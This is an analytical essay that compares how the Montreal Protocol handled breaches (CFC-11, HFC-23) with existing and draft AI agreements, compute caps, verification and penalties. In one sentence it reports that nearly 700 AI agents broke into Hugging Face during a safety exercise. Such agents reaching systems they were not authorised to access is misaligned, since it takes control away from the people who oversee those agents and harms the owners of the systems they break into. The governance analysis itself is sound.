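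Emissions then fell quickly. In a second paper in 2021, Montzka's team estimated that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the rise. Its emissions of CFC-12, which factories make in the same process, and of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, had also fallen. Old foam would not produce that pattern, so the combined decline is good evidence that factories had stopped making CFC-11.

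The timing suggests that exposure and the inspections ended most of the production, but not which mattered more, because the scientific paper, the investigators' report and the first inspections all came within a few months. The foam from those years is still in buildings and will leak for decades.

### Why the parties never declared a breach

The parties never declared China in non-compliance over CFC-11, and the Implementation Committee never recommended it. In November 2018 the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. The technical panel, called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), delivered its final report, *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)*, in September 2019. The Committee later discussed how the non-compliance procedure might deal with illegal production and trade in general.

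The main reason is that most cases start when a party's own figures exceed its limit, and China's did not. In 1998 the legal experts had refused to give the Secretariat the power to act on information from any source, partly because they feared that unofficial figures would contradict official ones, as they did here. Another government could still have filed a complaint using the published measurements as evidence, but none did. China was the largest producer of the treaty's remaining chemicals, and only its own inspectors could close the factories, so other governments had good reason to avoid a confrontation.

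China also treated the production as a crime by private companies. This is a reason for a mild response, but a poor reason to deny that a breach occurred. Article 2A requires each party to "ensure" that production stays within the limit, which was zero, and it makes no exception for factories that the government did not know about. Since Chinese inspectors confirmed that companies had made CFC-11 illegally, China was almost certainly over its limit. The parties never declared China in breach over these factories, which it had shut down itself, although they did declare Zambia in breach because of a counting error.

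Money gave the other parties less influence over China than it had over Russia. The Multilateral Fund agreed in 1999 to pay China 150 million dollars to close its CFC factories, and it finished paying years before the new production began. The Fund was still paying for China's HCFC phase-out and could have made those grants conditional on better controls. But paying to close existing factories doesn't stop people from building new ones, and a small plant that makes CFC-11 is fairly easy to build.

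### HFC-23: a gap since 2015

A second discrepancy, involving HFC-23, remains unexplained. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product, at 1 to 4% of the output. IISD, the institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes it as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. Factories can capture and burn it. Parties to the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy it "to the extent practicable" since 2020, or since they ratified the amendment if that was later.

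Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) estimated global emissions of HFC-23 from its concentration in the air in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. The concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion from 2022 to 2023, when it reached 36.8. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, and the gas lasts about 228 years on average.

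Added to the air: 0.97 × 12,400 = 12,000 tonnes

Destroyed in the air: (36.8 / 228) × 12,400 = 2,000 tonnes

Emitted: 12,000 + 2,000 = 14,000 tonnes

The panel's own estimate for 2023 was 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) has the newest comparison, which covers 2024. Governments reported 1,003 tonnes of by-product HFC-23 emissions that year. Adding every other known source brings the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, but air measurements again gave about 14,000. Other gases that turn into HFC-23 in the air account for no more than about 200 tonnes a year.

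The treaty counts a tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A gap of 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes therefore equals 155 to 185 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about a thousand times the excess for which the parties declared Zambia in breach.

For twenty years before 2015, the reports and the air measurements roughly agreed. During part of that time, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, and a UN scheme verified the amounts. The market for these credits ended in 2015. The technical panel mentioned the coincidence in timing at the parties' 2025 meeting, but said any link would be speculative.

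The remaining explanations are that factories destroyed less HFC-23 than governments reported, or that the gas comes from a source that nobody has identified or correctly measured. Even if the first is correct, some of the reported destruction must have been real. Governments reported destroying or reusing about 23,000 tonnes in 2023, and the gap was about 12,000 tonnes. If the measurements are right, factories must have destroyed or reused at least about 11,000 tonnes, nearly half of the reported amount.

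Regional estimates show where part of the gap arises. The table lists Montzka and colleagues' estimates for 2023, in tonnes. The reported figures do not all cover the same sources, and Europe's is from 2022.

| Area | Estimate from the air | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Under 10 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 |
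| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | Under 10 for all of Japan |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the global gap between reported and measured emissions. Its emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021 and have not fallen since. South Korea, western Japan and north-western Europe also emitted several times what they reported, though in much smaller amounts. North Korea's reported emissions match the measurements, which is some evidence that the one party under suspension reports honestly.

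More than half of global emissions come from areas that these estimates do not cover. The station on Jeju cannot detect all of China's emissions, and no recent estimates exist for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina. China or other countries may therefore be responsible for much more of the gap.

### Decisions about monitoring

The Environmental Investigation Agency said after the 2025 meeting that the HFC-23 gap raised concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment. The parties have treated the gap as a scientific question. It is harder to call a breach than the CFC-11 production was, because the phrase "to the extent practicable" sets no numerical limit. The Multilateral Fund interprets the phrase as emissions of 0.1% of HCFC-22 output. The air measurements imply 1.1%, but that figure includes any emissions from other sources.

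In November 2025 Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland proposed asking the two panels for another update. Sollberger and colleagues reported that one delegation wanted the request to mention the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the wording. The parties asked for a further analysis of the global gap. They also invited, but did not require, parties with HCFC-22 factories to explain by 28 February 2026 how they estimate their emissions, and to report how much HFC-23 they had generated, captured and destroyed in 2025.

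At the same meeting the parties continued the search for new monitoring sites they had begun in 2024. Advisers had identified ten locations, and the parties gave the Secretariat up to 100,000 dollars to assess them. Each site needs the consent of the countries concerned. A country that refuses can still be monitored from abroad, as the Jeju station in South Korea does with China's emissions, but a large country's interior may be out of range of any foreign station.

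The parties were still discussing the problem a year later. KT Press reported calls for better estimates, reporting and monitoring around their November 2026 meeting in Kigali.

### The Committee's review of its own cases

In 2025 the Committee discussed a Secretariat paper on problems that had recurred in ten years of the Committee's cases. Late data was one of the main problems, and the Secretariat had also listed it in an assessment of its own risks. According to UNEP's report on the autumn meeting, 170 of 198 parties reported their 2024 data by the 30 September deadline. Only 74 had reported by 30 June, the earlier date that the parties encourage, and that number had been falling for several years.

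The Committee responded by deciding to count only reports received by 31 October, the first day of its meeting, and to name any party that had still not reported. It also decided not to accept provisional data. Thirteen parties had not reported when the Secretariat prepared its figures. Nine of them did so in time, leaving Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe in breach of the duty to report.

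Members wanted to know more about how import licensing works in practice. Parties tell the Secretariat that they have a licensing system, but customs officers may ignore it. One member suggested a checklist of features that a new system should have. Others raised online sales, weak enforcement, and the difficulty of counting the ingredients of HFC mixtures.

These are sensible improvements for governments that report in good faith but make mistakes. The discussion that UNEP recorded did not cover factories missing from a government's figures, partly because the review drew on cases that had reached the Committee, and the CFC-11 production never became such a case.

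The Secretariat also told the Committee that every party that had left cells blank on its forms in the previous decade had later confirmed that the blanks meant zero. This clarifies what the parties reported, but a reported zero can be false, as China's was for CFC-11 in the years of illegal production.

### Breaches by companies

The managerial approach explains the Chinese government's part in the CFC-11 case fairly well. Thousands of small companies made or used foam, local officials were responsible for checking them, and there is no public proof that the central government knew about the production. Once others had exposed it, the government acted without a caution from the parties. But China was not short of money or officials by then. Its inspectors did in about a year what they had not done in the previous six, so the earlier failure was at least partly a matter of priorities, as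 Downs argued about capacity problems in general.

The enforcement approach explains the companies' behavior more convincingly. They broke the law because the banned chemical was cheaper and better, hid what they were doing, and stopped when the risk of being caught rose. Penalties mattered, but they came from Chinese courts and inspectors, not from the treaty. The parties' threats could have worked only by giving the Chinese government a reason to police its industry, and nobody outside the government knows how much such threats mattered.

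Inside China, events also resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, though the government started near the middle, with inspections and prosecutions. The treaty's parties never tested escalation, because they asked questions, received promises, and saw emissions fall before they had to decide on a further step.

HFC-23 is a less encouraging case. Scientists have reported the gap for years and traced part of it to eastern China, yet emissions there were higher in 2023 than in 2021. Publicity may have worked better for CFC-11 because investigators could name companies that were using it. Nobody has publicly matched the missing HFC-23 to particular factories. Capturing and burning the gas also costs money, and factories earn much less from doing it since the credits ended.

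Measurements downwind of individual HCFC-22 factories would help identify the cause. If a factory emits far more than it reports, its government can inspect the equipment and penalise the owner, and the other parties can judge the government's response. If the factories' reports prove accurate, the gas must come from somewhere else, and neither help nor penalties will reduce the emissions until somebody finds the source.

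## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about breaches

The ozone treaty's parties can check a country's figures, or the gases in the air, against a numerical limit. The main international commitments on AI contain no such limit, so it is harder to tell when a government has broken them. Researchers have drafted stricter agreements that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system.

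### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council members.

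Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but each party can choose how. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

Each party sets up or names an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, the party reports to the Conference of the Parties, the convention's counterpart to the Meeting of the Parties, on what it has done. The Conference can make recommendations and help governments settle disputes amicably, but it has no committee like the Implementation Committee, no list of penalties and no fund. A party can leave at any time with about three months' notice.

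### The United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the Chinese one uses "AI" instead of "super intelligence".

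The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither government promised to limit anything. They had not defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said the US and Chinese governments would still need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings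 Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The channel was still a goal before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed it among the aims of the talks, along with sharing good practice in testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

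After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the governments did not include this in any written statement. They have also not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

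Bessent's own account leaves the scope of this understanding unclear. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" military actions, and most decisions in a war are not major. Chayes and Chayes listed this kind of ambiguity as a common source of breaches.

The United States puts economic pressure on China over AI, but it does so outside these arrangements. Four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the two countries' competition.

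### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

The companies promised four layers of control. The wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

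- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

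The accord does not create a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet and develop shared standards. For now, two auditors could apply different tests to two companies' similar models and reach different conclusions without either company breaking its promise.

Under the AI Responsibility Accord, an auditor that finds a fault reports it to the board committee, and the company is responsible for fixing it. The accord gives the government and the other companies no role in this process. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February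 2027.

### A draft treaty with a numerical limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, has published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of AI far more capable than people until it is safe.

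Their main limit is on training, the computation that adjusts a model's internal settings until it performs well. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
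| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. The limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum.

The draft treaty would also ban anyone from keeping a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they would need to reach each threshold is:

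10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

The largest unmonitored cluster could pass the reporting threshold in a week, but it would need two years at full speed to pass the threshold for the ban.

A technical body would check compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how their owners use them. For training runs that need approval, governments would have to hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. The draft also restricts research that could make AI more capable without more computing power. Governments would check this through their own intelligence services, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

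If a government finds a training run above the limits, it must halt the run and report it to the technical body. This resembles a self-submission under the ozone procedure. But under Article II of the draft, everyone is to assume that an unauthorised run above the limits was meant to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to destroy humanity. A government that miscounted its FLOP, as Zambia miscounted its refrigerants, would at first be presumed to have had that aim.

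If a member country is found to be working towards superintelligence, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, which approves special inspections. Under Article III, the Council makes these decisions by consensus, so as worded, either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Australia raised a similar concern about the ozone procedure in 1998.

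Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it only when researchers have solved problems of AI safety reliably for years and agree that their methods work, among other conditions.

### One agency with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international consortium run a highly secure facility, the only place in the world allowed to train models above a set threshold. They suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require companies that rent out computing power to block larger training runs, and would share the scientific and economic benefits of the consortium's work.

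Members would also verify each other's enforcement, though Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify how. They point out that these companies already record the size of their customers' training runs.

The penalty would be an export ban on AI chips, their designs and the machinery for making them. It would apply both to states outside the agreement and to members that break it, as Barrett advises for trade restrictions. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether a member that broke the agreement would lose its share of the benefits, or how a member could leave.

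*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains another draft treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

### Leaving on four months' notice

A country that dislikes its limits can break them or leave the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) focuses on leaving. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a cap on training like MIRI's, and he does not add a verification system of his own.

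Finke describes two ways other researchers expect members to respond to a breach of such an agreement. They might impose sanctions or take the case to the UN Security Council, or they might hold the keys to one another's AI hardware and shut it down by withholding the keys. Finke assumes that the keys do not exist and that great powers would face only minor material costs for a breach, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also thinks members would be more likely to cheat if they had no lawful way to leave.

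He therefore recommends that the agreement end after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

Finke bases the four months' notice of withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before it opened. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Four months is only a month longer than the ozone procedure gives a government to answer a letter. It is also short for a treaty, since about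 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

His survey of earlier treaties shows that governments do use withdrawal clauses. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, although the treaty had survived the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. Many governments do not recognise that withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea still bound by the treaty and in breach of it.

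### From managerial to enforcement

| Agreement or proposal | Response to a breach | How it ends or how members leave | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Recommendations and negotiation | About three months' notice | Managerial, without a fund |
| US–China dialogue and understanding | None announced | No rule announced | Managerial, with talks only |
| White House accord | The company fixes the fault and its board checks | Voluntary | Managerial, inside each company |
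| Finke | Loss of reputation, possibly sanctions | Five years, or four months' notice | Weak enforcement |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Export ban on chips | No rule proposed | Enforcement, with shared benefits for members |
| Scher and colleagues | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption | When the danger has passed | Enforcement, in steps |

The existing arrangements count as managerial mostly because they lack penalties, and they offer much less help than the first stage of the ozone procedure. The steps that Scher and colleagues propose look like escalation, but they start with diplomacy and include no help for a government that wants to comply but cannot control its companies.

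### What the proposals take from the ozone treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for their consortium, because countries agreed to phase out CFCs and moved to "safer HFC technology". Their account of ozone is roughly right, although the parties now limit HFCs too. But the Protocol is a weak precedent for a monopoly, since it left production with ordinary companies under national limits. Hausenloy and colleagues do not mention the non-compliance procedure or the Multilateral Fund, or that item C of the indicative list already allows a trade penalty against members.

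Finke takes more from the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which research came before limits. He reverses the order, putting limits first and using research to determine when to relax them. He correctly reports that a party can leave the ozone treaties after four years, with a year's notice, and that none has done so. He does not discuss the procedure for parties that stay and exceed their limits.

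## Would help or penalties suit AI agreements?

The AI agreements governments have signed so far contain no penalties and offer little help, while the stricter drafts rely mostly on sanctions and bans on chip exports. The ozone cases do not favour either help or penalties in general. Russian factories stopped making CFCs when donors paid them to close. Mauritania sent its missing data within days when it stood to lose its funding. North Korea lost its trade, got no aid and has not returned to compliance. These results depended on conditions such as the cost of substitutes and the power of the country involved, and AI differs from ozone in most of these respects.

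### How AI differs from ozone

| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of substitutes | Low for most uses | High for a limit on training, lower for safety tests |
| Number of producers | Many, and small plants were easy to build | Few leading developers and even fewer chip makers |
| What others can measure from outside | The gas itself, in the air | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
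| Dependence on aid | High in most developing countries | None in the leading states |
| Leverage through trade | Yearly supplies of the chemicals | New chips, but not those already installed |
| Power of the likely violator | Usually small | Very large |

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists agreed on the danger, industry had alternatives, and developing countries received money and technology. AI moves faster, and competitors gain more from getting ahead. Refrigerator makers could switch to HFCs, coolants that don't harm ozone, and still sell refrigerators. Finke points out that an AI company that reaches a limit on training can also keep improving its models, because better data and algorithms make up for some of the missing computation. But this substitute defeats the purpose of the limit, since a better algorithm could produce a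 dangerous model with less computation.

Chip production is far more concentrated than CFC production ever was. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for leading AI chips, whereas modest equipment was enough to make CFC-11.

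This gives chip exporters leverage, but a ban on chips would act more slowly than a ban on HCFCs, which can hurt a country quickly. Cooling equipment leaks, so a country that depends on HCFCs needs new supplies every year. Chips keep working for years, so a country that lost its chip imports would keep its existing data centres and fall behind only as others bought newer chips.

The second limit is that the United States has already restricted chip sales to China, so it cannot threaten China with that loss again. North Korea was in a similar position, because UN sanctions had cut off most of its trade before the parties suspended its HCFC trade. The United States could still offer to lift its chip restrictions as a reward. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that if others could check how buyers use exported chips, governments could replace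 blanket bans with rules on use, and American companies could sell more.

Aid would give the other parties less influence in an AI agreement than it does under the ozone treaty. The Multilateral Fund could withhold payments from developing countries, but the United States and China need no grants. Countries without an AI industry may want chips, access to models or training for their officials, and a treaty could make these conditional on compliance. The other parties would have to provide what they promised, though, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the likely difficulties of agreements on advanced AI. North Korea could blame its breach of the ozone treaty on missing aid because its plan had depended on that aid from the start.

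How a violation is handled may depend most on the violator's power. The ozone parties suspended North Korea's trade without real debate, but they never declared China in breach over CFC-11, even though Chinese inspectors had confirmed illegal production. This matters for AI agreements because the countries most able to break an AI limit are the United States and China.

Similar problems have weakened security treaties. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*, including those on nuclear and chemical weapons. The bodies that inspect for these weapons can refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty against them, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, and the case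 was still largely unresolved in 2024. The United States and China could also use their vetoes to protect themselves.

### What outsiders could detect

Scientists found the hidden CFC-11 because the gas drifted to their measuring stations. Computation gives off heat but no distinctive gas. Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material, whose radiation border detectors can pick up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

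Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a data centre must be to escape detection. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000, its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The test used only public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 chips or more.

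Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table's times for both caps are minimums, because real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed.

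| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Could others find it from outside? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very unlikely | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely, even if someone tries to hide it | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a violator would need a very large site or many years. They would be little use for a cap of 10²⁴, because a site that outsiders would probably miss could break it in about two weeks. Governments that want the stricter cap would have to track the chips instead. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the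 rest, leaving about a million untraced. One in a thousand of those would be enough for a 1,000-chip site.

Checking what happens inside a known data centre is a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most technical methods need years of development. Inspectors could start sooner by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. One of the quicker technical options is a secure device that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years.

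Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Three use chips, network monitors or power sensors and still need work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which governments could use with little preparation.

People might not reliably reveal a breach. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from 1973, in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. More than 50,000 people worked in it, yet it stayed secret until a scientist defected in 1989. A hidden AI project would probably need far fewer people.

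### The cost of waiting 22 months

The ozone parties declared Tajikistan in breach in November 2025, 22 months after the end of the year in which it exceeded its limit. The delay did little harm to the climate, because the excess was about 33,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent and did not grow while the parties waited.

AI changes much more in that time. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for them. Several estimates from 2026, including Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's, put the doubling time at about four months. Over 22 months, that gives:

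22 / 4 = 5.5 doublings

2^5.5 ≈ 45

If an AI system could do one-hour tasks at the end of the year in which a country broke the rules, its successors would be able to do 45-hour tasks, more than a normal working week, by the time the parties declared the breach.

This calculation only extends a trend and is not evidence that the trend will continue. With a doubling time of seven months, the growth would be about ninefold. The trend also developed without a cap on training, and an effective cap should slow it. But a government that secretly ignored the cap might keep close to the old pace while the others slowed down.

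Much of the delay came from waiting for Tajikistan's data and then for the Secretariat's letter. An AI agreement could require governments to report large training runs before they start, as Scher and colleagues propose, and have a committee that meets every month. If a government had two weeks to report a problem and two weeks to answer questions, and the committee had four weeks to decide, the process would take about two months. The same trend would give growth of about 40% in that time.

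Faster decisions would also be wrong more often. Zambia needed eight months to find the counting error behind its apparent breach. An AI agreement could separate the decision to stop an activity from the decision that a country has broken the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of suspect computers while they investigate. If Zambia had miscounted chips under such an agreement, a pause would have cost it money, but nobody would have declared it in breach before the facts were clear.

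### The case for help and review

Many breaches of AI rules will probably be honest mistakes, because the rules are new and vague. Only one of the international AI instruments surveyed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is binding. Nobody has yet found good ways to measure many of the risks these rules address. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about training size or a test score may fail to capture the harm governments want to prevent. Two governments could then apply the same standard in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and a caution would punish one of them for the drafters' mistake.

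Many states also lack people who can test an AI system or inspect a data centre. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, lists these differences in capacity as an obstacle to cooperation. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on building AI capacity, and the Secretary-General has reported on voluntary ways to pay for it, but this is a much weaker promise than the Multilateral Fund.

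Rivals may also accept questions more readily than punishment. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who think inspections would not work look instead to how governments built trust over nuclear issues by sharing information and keeping their experts in contact. The World Internet Conference describes export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation.

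In August 2022, Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last American-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits, although neither could check the other as well as before. The treaty has since expired. The episode suggests that a rival may keep a promise without the threat of a penalty, at least for a while, but may also end inspections over an unrelated dispute.

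Help would do little for the leading AI companies and their governments, which already have enough money and experts. Review also depends on honest answers. Discussion could still be useful where standards are vague, because even experts disagree about what a safe model is. It would be less useful for a numerical cap on training, which a well-funded company can hardly exceed by misunderstanding it.

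### The case for penalties

A country that secretly trained a more powerful model than its rivals could gain a military or commercial lead. Each of the two leading powers would therefore have a strong reason to watch the other and respond, so the two-player game that Downs and colleagues used fits AI better than it fits the ozone treaty.

Either power could respond to a breach by resuming its own training, which Baker and colleagues include among the possible penalties. Handl objected that answering a breach in kind adds to the damage, but whether this is true of AI depends on what people fear most. If they mainly fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, resuming training restores the balance, and the threat is credible because the country making it would want to resume training anyway. If they mainly fear losing control of AI, a second unlawful training run adds to the danger.

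Harm from AI may also be irreversible, since anyone who obtains a model can copy it, and no fine can recall the copies. This supports prevention more than punishment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences that chips would need to run, or building chips that switch themselves off at a set limit. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering chips into monitored buildings, where an operator could cut the power to all of them at once.

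These tools could also give one government power over another's economy. A country might refuse to buy chips that a rival could disable. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch. This would make abuse less likely, but it would also let a violator's ally delay the response, much as Russia's veto protected Syria.

Japan warned in 1989 that penalties might drive countries out of the ozone treaty, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before facing any. An AI agreement could discourage withdrawal by cutting off chip sales to countries that leave, as the ozone treaty bans trade with non-parties. The threat would work best on countries that import all their chips and would do much less to keep the United States or China in.

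### Steps from questions to sanctions

Under an escalation approach, most cases would start with questions, and only a few would reach a penalty. For AI, the steps might look like this:

1. **Questions and help.** The treaty body asks for an explanation within days and offers experts who can help a government check its data or improve its controls. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of specialists for this, as in nuclear arms control.
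2. **Closer checks and temporary limits.** Inspectors concentrate on one company or site, ask for more access and, if necessary, have suspect computers switched off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests requiring the developer to fix the fault under closer monitoring, then suspending its certificate if it does not. Without one, it could no longer fully connect with the systems of those who comply.
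3. **Penalties.** Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's governing council could make a country hand over AI hardware and call for sanctions. Other governments could also stop chip exports or end the sharing of benefits.

The second step would fill the gap the ozone treaty leaves between a caution and suspension. Baker and colleagues would also allow small penalties when evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a country might otherwise commit many doubtful breaches that add up to a serious one.

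Whether inspectors ask questions before acting should depend on the danger. If they find signs of a banned training run, they should not spend three months exchanging letters first. They could demand a pause on the first day and ask questions while the computers are off. The government could still turn out to be innocent, as Zambia did.

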